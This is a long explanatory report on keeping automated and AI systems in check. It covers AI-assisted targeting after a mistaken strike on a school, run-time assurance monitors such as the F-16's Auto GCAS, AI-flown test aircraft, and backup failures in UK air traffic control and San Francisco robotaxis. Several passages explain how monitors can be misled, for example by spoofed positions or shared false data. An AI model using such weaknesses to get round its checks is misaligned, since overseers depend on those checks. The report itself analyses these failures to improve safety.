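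Militaries want faster targeting because the side that observes, decides and acts fastest has an advantage, as a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command told CNN in an article carried by KTVZ. A missile launcher that survives the first hour can move or fire. Faster targeting may therefore save lives on the attacker's side, and perhaps among civilians in the cities the launcher would have hit.

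Speed can also leave more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts could examine each target much more carefully. But if commanders use the saved time to strike ten times as many targets, the time for each one may not increase.

The argument is much stronger for a mobile launcher than for a building. The Minab compound was not going to move, so nothing prevented a check in January. An attacker wants to hit fixed bases by surprise on the first day, which requires fast strikes but still leaves time to review the targets beforehand. Stanley's statement also measures success by speed and the number of targets struck, and gives no count of those struck by mistake. Without that count, nobody outside the military can judge whether faster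 targeting raised or lowered the error rate per strike.

### An AI check on AI-assisted targets

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Some CENTCOM staff had believed it already had essentially this function. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

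Whether the new check is independent depends on what the AI reads. If it reads the DIA entry and documents based on it, it will find them consistent because they all repeat the same label. A recent satellite picture or the school's own website would be independent of the entry, and either could have exposed the error at Minab. The public information is therefore probably the most valuable of the changes. But an enemy could also use it for deception, for example by labeling a barracks as a clinic on a public map, so analysts cannot rely on a public listing alone.

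The check could make much better use of reviewers' time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and that the AI flags eight of them along with 5% of the sound entries, for a total of about 58 flags. The 20 reviewers in the earlier illustration could then spend about four hours on each flagged target instead of 14 minutes on every target. But the two wrong entries that the AI missed would get no human review unless the team reserved some time for unflagged targets. A team under pressure is likely to skip that review, and a better tool would make skipping it easier to justify.

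Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. An analyst who sees a flag can remove the target from a plan, but the database keeps the old label for the next user until somebody changes it. The 2019 discovery was wasted in much the same way.

### What US policy requires of human judgement

The best-known US rule on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and was last substantially revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define which levels are appropriate or set a minimum time for a decision.

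The directive governs weapons, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven recommends targets to people, which makes it a decision-support tool. A blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also distinguishes such tools from autonomous weapons. Maven by itself appears to fall outside the directive under its definitions. An officer could approve a target from a false record after a few seconds' thought, send a missile to the coordinates and still comply with the directive.

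Other rules cover the person who approves the strike. Global Security Review argues that humans remain in control, citing the Army's targeting manual, which makes commanders the final authority. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What counts as feasible is debatable in a fast campaign, but at Minab a public website and a recent picture, both easy to obtain, would have been enough. These rules establish who is responsible for a mistake, but they don't specify what evidence a commander must see before approving a target that software has recommended.

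Critics want Congress to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, argues that federal law does not clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) says the executive branch can waive or quietly revise a Pentagon directive without congressional approval. Human Rights Watch called in June for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would slow targeting but leave the old entries in the database.

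A bipartisan bill from three House members deals more directly with checking. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require human oversight of intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons and make commanders verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. That comes close to requiring an independent check, but a non-AI source can contain the same error as the AI's recommendation. People wrote the Minab entry without AI, and a commander who compared Maven's recommendation with the database would have found that they agreed. The requirement would be more effective if it called for a recent source that the recommendation had not used.

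### Whether human approval is enough

Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing was very probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing mostly presented the critics' case.

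Their warning nevertheless matches concerns inside the military. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told Albergotti that there is a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Defenders of current practice reply that a person still decides. David Petraeus, another retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes. He is probably right, but that does not answer the critics, because the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 also made the final decision. They had about a minute to decide and no information that contradicted the computer.

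As with Hawley's Patriot crews, approval is a useful check only if the approver has the time and information to act on a doubt. The Pentagon could test this in an exercise by adding known civilian sites to the target list and counting how many the reviewers remove at 100 targets a day and at 1,000. In real campaigns, it could record what each approver looked at, for how long, and how often they rejected a target. Such records may not exist. When journalists and others asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press.

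## Automatic safety monitors in fighter aircraft

At Minab and in the Patriot batteries, people were supposed to check the computer's output, but on some fighter aircraft a computer monitors the pilot and takes the controls for a few seconds if the pilot is about to hit the ground. Engineers call the general method run-time assurance. Its use on the F-16 has been saving pilots for about a decade, and the US Air Force is now testing safety limits on AI-flown aircraft.

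### How run-time assurance works

A primary controller does the flying. It can be a person, an ordinary autopilot or a learned AI model. A monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to lose its last chance of staying within a safety limit. If so, a backup controller takes over with a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified separately. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, express this as a switching rule, which in words is:

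command to the aircraft = backup command if the monitor's condition holds, otherwise the primary controller's command

The condition has to hold before the aircraft breaks the limit, because afterwards the backup cannot help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the car in the smaller set of situations from which braking still works. For a car that brakes at a constant rate *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, the boundary of that set is:

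highest safe speed = √(2*ad*)

If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, a car 25 metres from the wall is safe at up to 20 metres per second. One formula can rarely describe all the situations in which an aircraft is safe, so its monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current position and check whether the path stays clear.

The monitor checks only where the aircraft is going, not how the primary controller chose its command. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor and backup once and keep them when the primary controller changes. This is useful if the primary controller is a neural network that nobody can fully verify. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the method should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

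### A dive in numbers

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 600 feet per second. The backup manoeuvre first rolls the wings level, which takes one second and 600 feet. It then pulls out of the dive, which takes four seconds and another 1,200 feet if the rate of descent falls steadily to zero. The whole recovery takes five seconds and 1,800 feet.

| Height now | Lowest point if recovery starts now | What the monitor does |
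|---|---|---|
| 6,000 feet | 4,200 feet | Leaves the pilot in control |
| 3,600 feet | 1,800 feet | Leaves the pilot in control |
| 2,700 feet | 900 feet | Takes over, with 1.5 seconds to spare |
| 1,800 feet | 0 feet | Should already have acted |
| 1,500 feet | Below the ground | Cannot prevent the crash |

A spoken warning at 2,700 feet would come too late for a pilot who needs two seconds to react, because the aircraft would already be at 1,500 feet. A monitor that acts this late therefore has to fly the recovery itself.

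EurAsian Times reports similar figures for one F-22 recovery. The system took over at 4,520 feet above the water, when the jet was flying at 800 miles per hour with its nose 42 degrees down. That is a descent of about 785 feet per second, so the jet was less than six seconds from the water. Its lowest point was 1,730 feet. If the system had taken over 2.2 seconds later, the jet would have lost that remaining height at its original rate of descent.

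### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. An engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system locates the aircraft from GPS and inertial navigation data and scans the terrain ahead. It reduces that terrain to a profile of the highest points and constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. If that path comes within a buffer distance of the profile, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

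The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. Engineers can verify a single fixed manoeuvre thoroughly, though a library of more sophisticated ones might sometimes lose less height. Pilots also learn to fly this manoeuvre themselves, and Hobbs and colleagues attribute much of the pilots' good opinion of the system to this familiarity.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The instructor was an independent monitor but could not override the student's controls. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

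### How many pilots it has saved

The most recent dated count of aircraft saved by Auto GCAS is 12 F-16s and three F-22s, from The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (April 2022). *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the same number of F-16s, with 13 pilots aboard. The F-22 has one seat, so the total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives a count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which is probably older.

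Deciding what counts as a save takes judgement, because nobody can know what the pilot would have done without the system. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one. By Lockheed Martin's count, the total would be 13 aircraft and 14 pilots saved. The judgement is much easier when the pilot was unconscious. Two pilots blacked out over Nevada in separate incidents in 2020, and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. The Safety Center told Popular Science that both woke during the pull-up and helped complete it.

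Lockheed Martin reports that crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. But both figures come from organisations that developed the system, and a count of saves leaves out the crashes it failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups. According to the U.S. Air Force, 103 test flights had produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by autumn 2010.

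Other fleets are adopting automatic ground collision avoidance systems (Auto GCAS). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers. On 2 December 2026, the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a similar system on Israel's F-16s.

### Why it waits, and how the pilot can stop it

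Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so a cautious monitor would keep interrupting them. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. This ranking proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

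To find out how long the system should wait before acting, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers settled on 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a system that acts after that point interrupts only pilots who are in trouble.

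Pilots could be expected to tolerate few false pull-ups, because real saves are rare. The system made twelve F-16 saves in about seven and a half years, or 1.6 a year across a fleet of more than 600 equipped aircraft. At that rate, an individual jet would need the system about once in 375 years. If each jet made one false pull-up a year, pilots would experience about 375 false pull-ups for every real one.

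Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high for a recovery. MCAS, by contrast, could push the nose down again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

An override is useful when the pilot knows better than the monitor. But up to 2022, the most common reason the monitor had to save an aircraft was spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose their sense of which way is up. A disoriented pilot could in principle fight a correct recovery. The designers accepted this risk, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

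### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. In its first AI flights in late 2022, AI agents manoeuvred against simulated opponents while staying within real airspace boundaries, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted fighter. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to ASDNews' *USAF Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024).

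A safety pilot is always aboard. FlightGlobal reports that, according to the Pentagon research agency DARPA, the two safety pilots did not have to intervene in the dogfight trials. Nobody aboard touched the controls on another flight in May 2024. These results are encouraging but cover few flights. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing that record if the underlying rate were one intervention in every eight flights. The software also changed between flights, so the flights did not test one fixed AI.

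The Aviationist (2026) reported in February 2026 that Lockheed Martin had tested missile-evasion AI on the X-62A, again with test pilots who could disengage it. Two more programmes followed in April. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) describes one of them, HAVE HEAT, in which an AI agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. The agent tracked a real T-38 jet with an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Using a real sensor makes the test more realistic, but it also means that a sensor error could now misdirect the aircraft.

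The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's AI agent on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) says the rules should keep autonomous systems within limits set by an operator. Neither article lists those limits or reports how often the rules were triggered or the pilots intervened during April. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules caught errors or were never triggered.

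The safety pilots are also a better human check than most crews could provide. They are test pilots who expect the software to misbehave, and they only have to watch it for short flights, whereas Bainbridge thought people could not keep watch through long, uneventful periods. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot aboard.

### Fighters that direct uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft alongside its crewed fighters. In a company-funded demonstration on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 Avenger drone from the cockpit. The drone's maker told Breaking Defense (2025) that this was the first known time an F-22 pilot had done so. *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot sent the drone on patrols and through simulated engagements in a later test.

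In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one of the new jets, a YFQ-44A. The pilot gave high-level orders and the drone's software decided how to carry them out (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot therefore sees whether the drone is doing roughly the right thing, but not each decision behind it.

That test used one drone. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that the Air Force has ordered two drone designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Proposals range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned in December that "we risk drowning people in the data".

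Suppose each drone needs one decision a minute and each decision takes the pilot ten seconds. Three drones would take up half of the pilot's time, and eight would need 80 seconds of attention every minute, not counting the time needed to fly the fighter. One wrong order could also send all eight drones to the wrong place.

The Air Force has promised that a person will decide on every weapon release, and its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* calls human oversight a foundational principle. The drones can already fire, and Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported the latest missile test on 2 December. But Cropsey's warning suggests that the person deciding, like a Patriot crew, may have little time to judge.

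Automatic monitors could relieve the pilot of some of this work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. Software can check that distance for eight drones at once without tiring, though it cannot check whether the pilot was right to send them.

### Where a monitor fails

A monitor prevents only those breaches that engineers have defined and sensors can measure. Auto GCAS, for example, does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. That requires a separate system, which chooses among nine manoeuvres, and designers must then ensure that a manoeuvre to avoid the ground does not put one jet in another's path.

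*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such monitors mainly guard against immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. It adds a check on whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check could stop a drone from accepting an order that leaves it without fuel to return, though someone would still have to mark any restricted areas on the map.

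A monitor can also receive the same false input as the system it monitors. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the inertial navigation failed, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks for missing signals and impossible values, and does not act if equipment it needs has failed. These checks are better at catching a broken sensor than a plausible false reading. A spoofed position a mile from the true one is still a possible value, but it could make the system match the aircraft to the wrong terrain, much as false positions misled ships' displays that seemed independent.

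The software's model of its own aircraft can also be wrong. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new high-performance design. The company did not blame a safety monitor, but a monitor that used the same weight calculation could have predicted a recovery the aircraft could not fly.

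A monitor with the authority to act can also cause harm. For example, an automatic 5g pull-up behind a refuelling tanker could send the jet into the tanker. Setting a monitor to intervene less readily reduces such errors but makes it miss more real emergencies, and the right balance depends on the job. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where an unnecessary reopening does almost no harm and failing to detect a person is much worse.

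### Why the ground is easier than a school

A monitor that stopped strikes on schools would have been valuable at Minab. The backup action would have been simple, because holding fire against a fixed building is nearly always safe, but it is hard to get the trigger condition right.

| | Hitting the ground | Striking a school |
|---|---|---|
| What defines the limit | Height above the terrain | What people use the building for |
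| Evidence | Position, speed and a terrain map | Records, pictures and reports that may disagree |
| How the answer changes | Hills hardly move | A barracks can become a school behind the same walls |
| When an error shows | Within seconds | After weeks, or never |

A monitor can use geometry and physics to calculate whether an aircraft's path meets the ground, and engineers could test those calculations 1,670 times in the air, but no instrument measures whether a building is a school. A learned classifier could estimate that from pictures, but a monitor that relied on one would no longer be simpler or easier to verify than the system it checks. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of a vision system that picks the wrong building for an airstrike. That building happens to contain enemy combatants too, so the strike looks like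 a success and nobody discovers the error.

Software can still monitor conditions that tend to accompany such errors, including the age of a database entry, the date of the latest picture and the distance to the nearest listed school. According to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike. Auto GCAS, by contrast, acts even if nobody heeds a warning. A targeting monitor with similar authority would block an old entry until someone had examined a recent picture.

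The extra work would be manageable for fixed targets. If 300 of 1,000 entries were too old and each took ten minutes to check, 20 reviewers would need two and a half hours. But the block would not stop a strike if somebody had renewed the wrong label last month without looking at the building, because the software would check the age of the entry, not what was in the building.

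## When the backup fails or is overloaded: British air traffic control in 2023 and San Francisco robotaxis in 2025

Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself and returns control to the pilot within seconds. Many other systems respond to trouble by stopping and leaving the work to a second computer or to people. That can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. The second computer may have the same flaw as the first, as in British air traffic control in August 2023, or too many machines may need help at once, as Waymo's driverless taxis did in San Francisco in December 2025.

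### Two computers stop in 20 seconds

NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, uses the program FPRSA-R to process airlines' flight plans. It works out which part of each route crosses UK airspace and sends the details to controllers. In the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), an outside panel traced how one valid flight plan stopped the program.

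The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, had added waypoints (named positions along the route), as it normally does. At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August, FPRSA-R found where the flight would enter UK airspace and searched for where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added, because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

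FPRSA-R treated this as a critical error, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. All automatic processing had ended about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them against a fire or a power failure. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so for this flaw the shared fraction in the beta-factor model was 1. The flaw was also hard to discover through use. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, but this combination had not occurred in the more than 15 million flight plans the program had processed.

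NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when it wrote the program. The 2018 version happened to contain another check that would have sent this flight plan to a person and let the software keep processing the others. The supplier left that check out of a major rewrite in 2021. NATS did not know the check had existed until tests in June 2024.

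### Why stopping was safe but disruptive

Controllers use flight data to keep aircraft apart, so wrong data can be more dangerous than missing data. The program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many were. Skipping the plan was also risky, because airlines send messages that amend earlier ones, and an amendment may make no sense without the original. Stopping kept doubtful data away from controllers and set off an alarm for an engineer.

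Controllers also had some leeway because their computers held flight data for the next four hours and staff could enter changes by hand. The panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure, so by that measure the design worked.

On a busy day FPRSA-R handles 700 to 800 flight plans an hour, but staff could enter only about 60 by hand. The main control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, meant for the few plans the program rejected, and staff at the Scottish centre had no training in entering full plans. Staff also had to concentrate on updating flights already in the air, because the stored data became less accurate as those flights changed speed, height or route. NATS therefore had to reduce the number of flights to what its staff could handle.

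| Time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 | Both computers stop | No limit |
| 11:00 | First limit takes effect | 360 |
| 12:30 | NATS tightens the limit | 60 |
| 12:32 | Stored flight data run out | 60 |
| 12:39 | Supplier joins a call with NATS engineers | 60 |
| 13:00 | NATS tightens the limit again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 18:03 | Last restrictions end | No limit |

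The UK Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 were delayed for less time. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Processing was down for six hours, but some airlines and airports needed up to a week to recover because aircraft and crews had ended the day in the wrong places.

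The panel accepted that stopping was safe but thought the system should have quarantined the flight plan. NATS and the supplier replied that the backup was mainly meant for hardware faults. The supplier agreed that, with hindsight, the design should not have given the backup a plan that had just stopped the first computer.

### Why the repair took so long

Restarting FPRSA-R did not help, because the system that delivers flight plans kept the Los Angeles plan at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that the plan had been processed. Whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the same plan arrived and stopped FPRSA-R again.

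NATS called in help in its usual order. The engineer on site tried a restart. A specialist, who was on call at home because it was a public holiday, tried to fix the fault remotely and then reached the site at 11:47. NATS contacted a design expert at 11:53 and brought in the supplier at 12:39. NATS's experts knew the two systems separately, but the supplier's engineers understood how the systems were connected, and estimate that they found the solution within half an hour.

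Automatic processing resumed an hour and 48 minutes after the supplier joined. If NATS had called an hour after the failure and everything else had gone the same way, processing would have resumed at about 11:20, more than an hour before the stored data ran out. This estimate is optimistic because NATS's engineers had ruled out several causes by the time the supplier joined, which saved the supplier time. But a rule to call the supplier after a fixed delay costs far less than extra staff.

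### The San Francisco power cut

A Waymo car drives itself but can send a remote worker a request to confirm a decision. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The company had set up these requests as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

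In written answers to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above the usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

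The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but this total is a poor measure of how it coped after 5 p.m. Waymo also logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these were at dark lights, and some were due to ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

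The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in a San Francisco Standard article reposted by LightSource, confirmed that poor local connectivity had delayed some replies. Waymo has not published how much of the delay came from the network and how much from a shortage of staff.

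Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars were mostly doing what their designers intended. But the designers had chosen to have them wait in a traffic lane for an answer, which was reasonable only while answers came quickly.

### A second queue for the emergency services

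Firefighters and police can call a hotline to ask Waymo to move a stalled car, but the hotline was overloaded too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the agency and the city's emergency services, reports 31 calls to the hotline by emergency dispatchers. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

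The city received reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which cancelled new trips but did not move the cars already in the road. Over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but according to KQED, Waymo knew of 62 cases in which its own roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a vehicle.

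Some cars were also blocking one another, as a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out. Staff may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

The problem was serious, but these figures do not measure its full effect. The city says it cannot easily separate the disruption caused by Waymo from that caused by the power cut, and its staff were too busy to record every incident. State regulators do not appear to have published a formal finding on the stoppages, but in April 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission began considering what further reporting and safety rules driverless passenger services need.

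### How a small queue gets out of hand

Suppose 800 cars each ask for help about once every 100 minutes, which adds up to about eight requests a minute. Ten remote workers who each handle one request a minute can keep up, with some time to spare. If the requests are independent, 30 would arrive in the same minute only about once in 900 years, so ten workers seem to be enough.

A power cut removes that independence because every car encounters dark traffic lights at the same time. If each car now sends a request about once every 27 minutes, 30 requests arrive each minute. The workers answer 10, so the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one in the queue will wait half an hour.

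The queue also remains after the surge ends. When requests fall back to eight a minute, the workers can clear only two waiting requests a minute, so they need another two and a half hours to finish the backlog. The table compares some ways of handling the same 15-minute surge.

| Response | Longest queue | Longest wait | Queue clears, counted from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, no other change | 300 | 30 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes |
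| Twenty workers | 150 | 7.5 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Ten workers, new requests stop after 5 minutes | 100 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ten workers, cars resolve two-thirds of the requests themselves | Almost none | Very short | No lasting queue |

In this example, stopping new requests early works better than doubling the staff, although the longest wait is slightly longer. In practice, requests are hard to stop completely because cars already on the road must still get past the dark traffic lights. The example also leaves out that a waiting car sends no further requests, which limits the queue, but may block other cars, which then need help too.

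British controllers faced the same problem. With flight plans arriving at 800 an hour and staff entering 60, the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour. NATS avoided this by holding aircraft on the ground. Waymo had no equally simple way to reduce demand from cars already in traffic.

### What changed, and what happened next

According to Waymo, an alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights surge, so that they can respond sooner than on 20 December. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This second change is probably more valuable because it prevents much of the queue from forming. At a city hearing in March 2026, company representatives also described a system for prioritising problems and said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many staff they had added.

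California's new rules mainly address the needs of emergency services. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, local officials can also declare an electronic no-entry zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The state can now restrict a company's fleet size where public safety requires it, and CDLLife also lists limits on location, speed and weather. Someone can answer the phone within 30 seconds and still be unable to move the car, so the rule on leaving a zone matters more, provided the cars can still receive the order and drive.

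On 4 July 2026, some Waymo robotaxis idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). The fix for dark traffic lights could not have helped, because the shared cause of failure this time was a traffic jam. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

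Waymo did better in a storm in November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 a.m. Two cars still got stuck on flooded streets. Having fewer cars on the road reduces the number of simultaneous requests for remote help, but this approach depends on advance warning, which the company would not have before an earthquake.

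### Designing for everyone needing help at once

A backup with different software would have protected NATS against this flaw, unless its programmers had made the same mistake. NATS already uses different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considers it too expensive for flight plans. Quarantining the plan would have been cheaper. Keeping the 2018 version of the program as the backup might also have been cheaper, and that version could have handled the plan that stopped its successor. However, the 2021 rewrite accommodated a change to the airspace, so the old version would have needed modification too.

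Different data can matter as much as different software, as with the single GPS feed on Rosco Poplar's bridge. The GPS position was false, but the Los Angeles flight plan was valid and still caused disruption. An attacker who knew of the flaw could in principle have filed such a plan on purpose. NATS has since added a filter to catch such plans before they reach FPRSA-R.

Hiring enough people for the worst day is expensive. NATS calculated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to replace 80% of the program's capacity through the busiest seven months. Even if the extra staff prevented the whole cost of a failure like the one in 2023, hiring them would save money or break even only if such a failure occurred at least every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more typing errors. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified the expansion, but recommended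 having more skilled engineers on site in busy periods. Extra staff would also need regular practice, as pilots do to be able to take over from automation.

Waymo said in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. If every car in a city needs help at once, no affordable number of operators will be enough. A company can still plan for a surge in requests to several times the normal level, and borrow staff from other cities if the emergency is local.

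The alternative is a safe state that needs no human. For a robotaxi, that could mean pulling over and parking if nobody answers within a minute or two. Stopping in the lane protects the passengers from a risky crossing but blocks any ambulance behind the car. Parking would be better for both the passengers and the ambulance, but a car in a jam may have nowhere to go, so it has to start looking for a space before the streets fill up. It also needs enough battery to wait.

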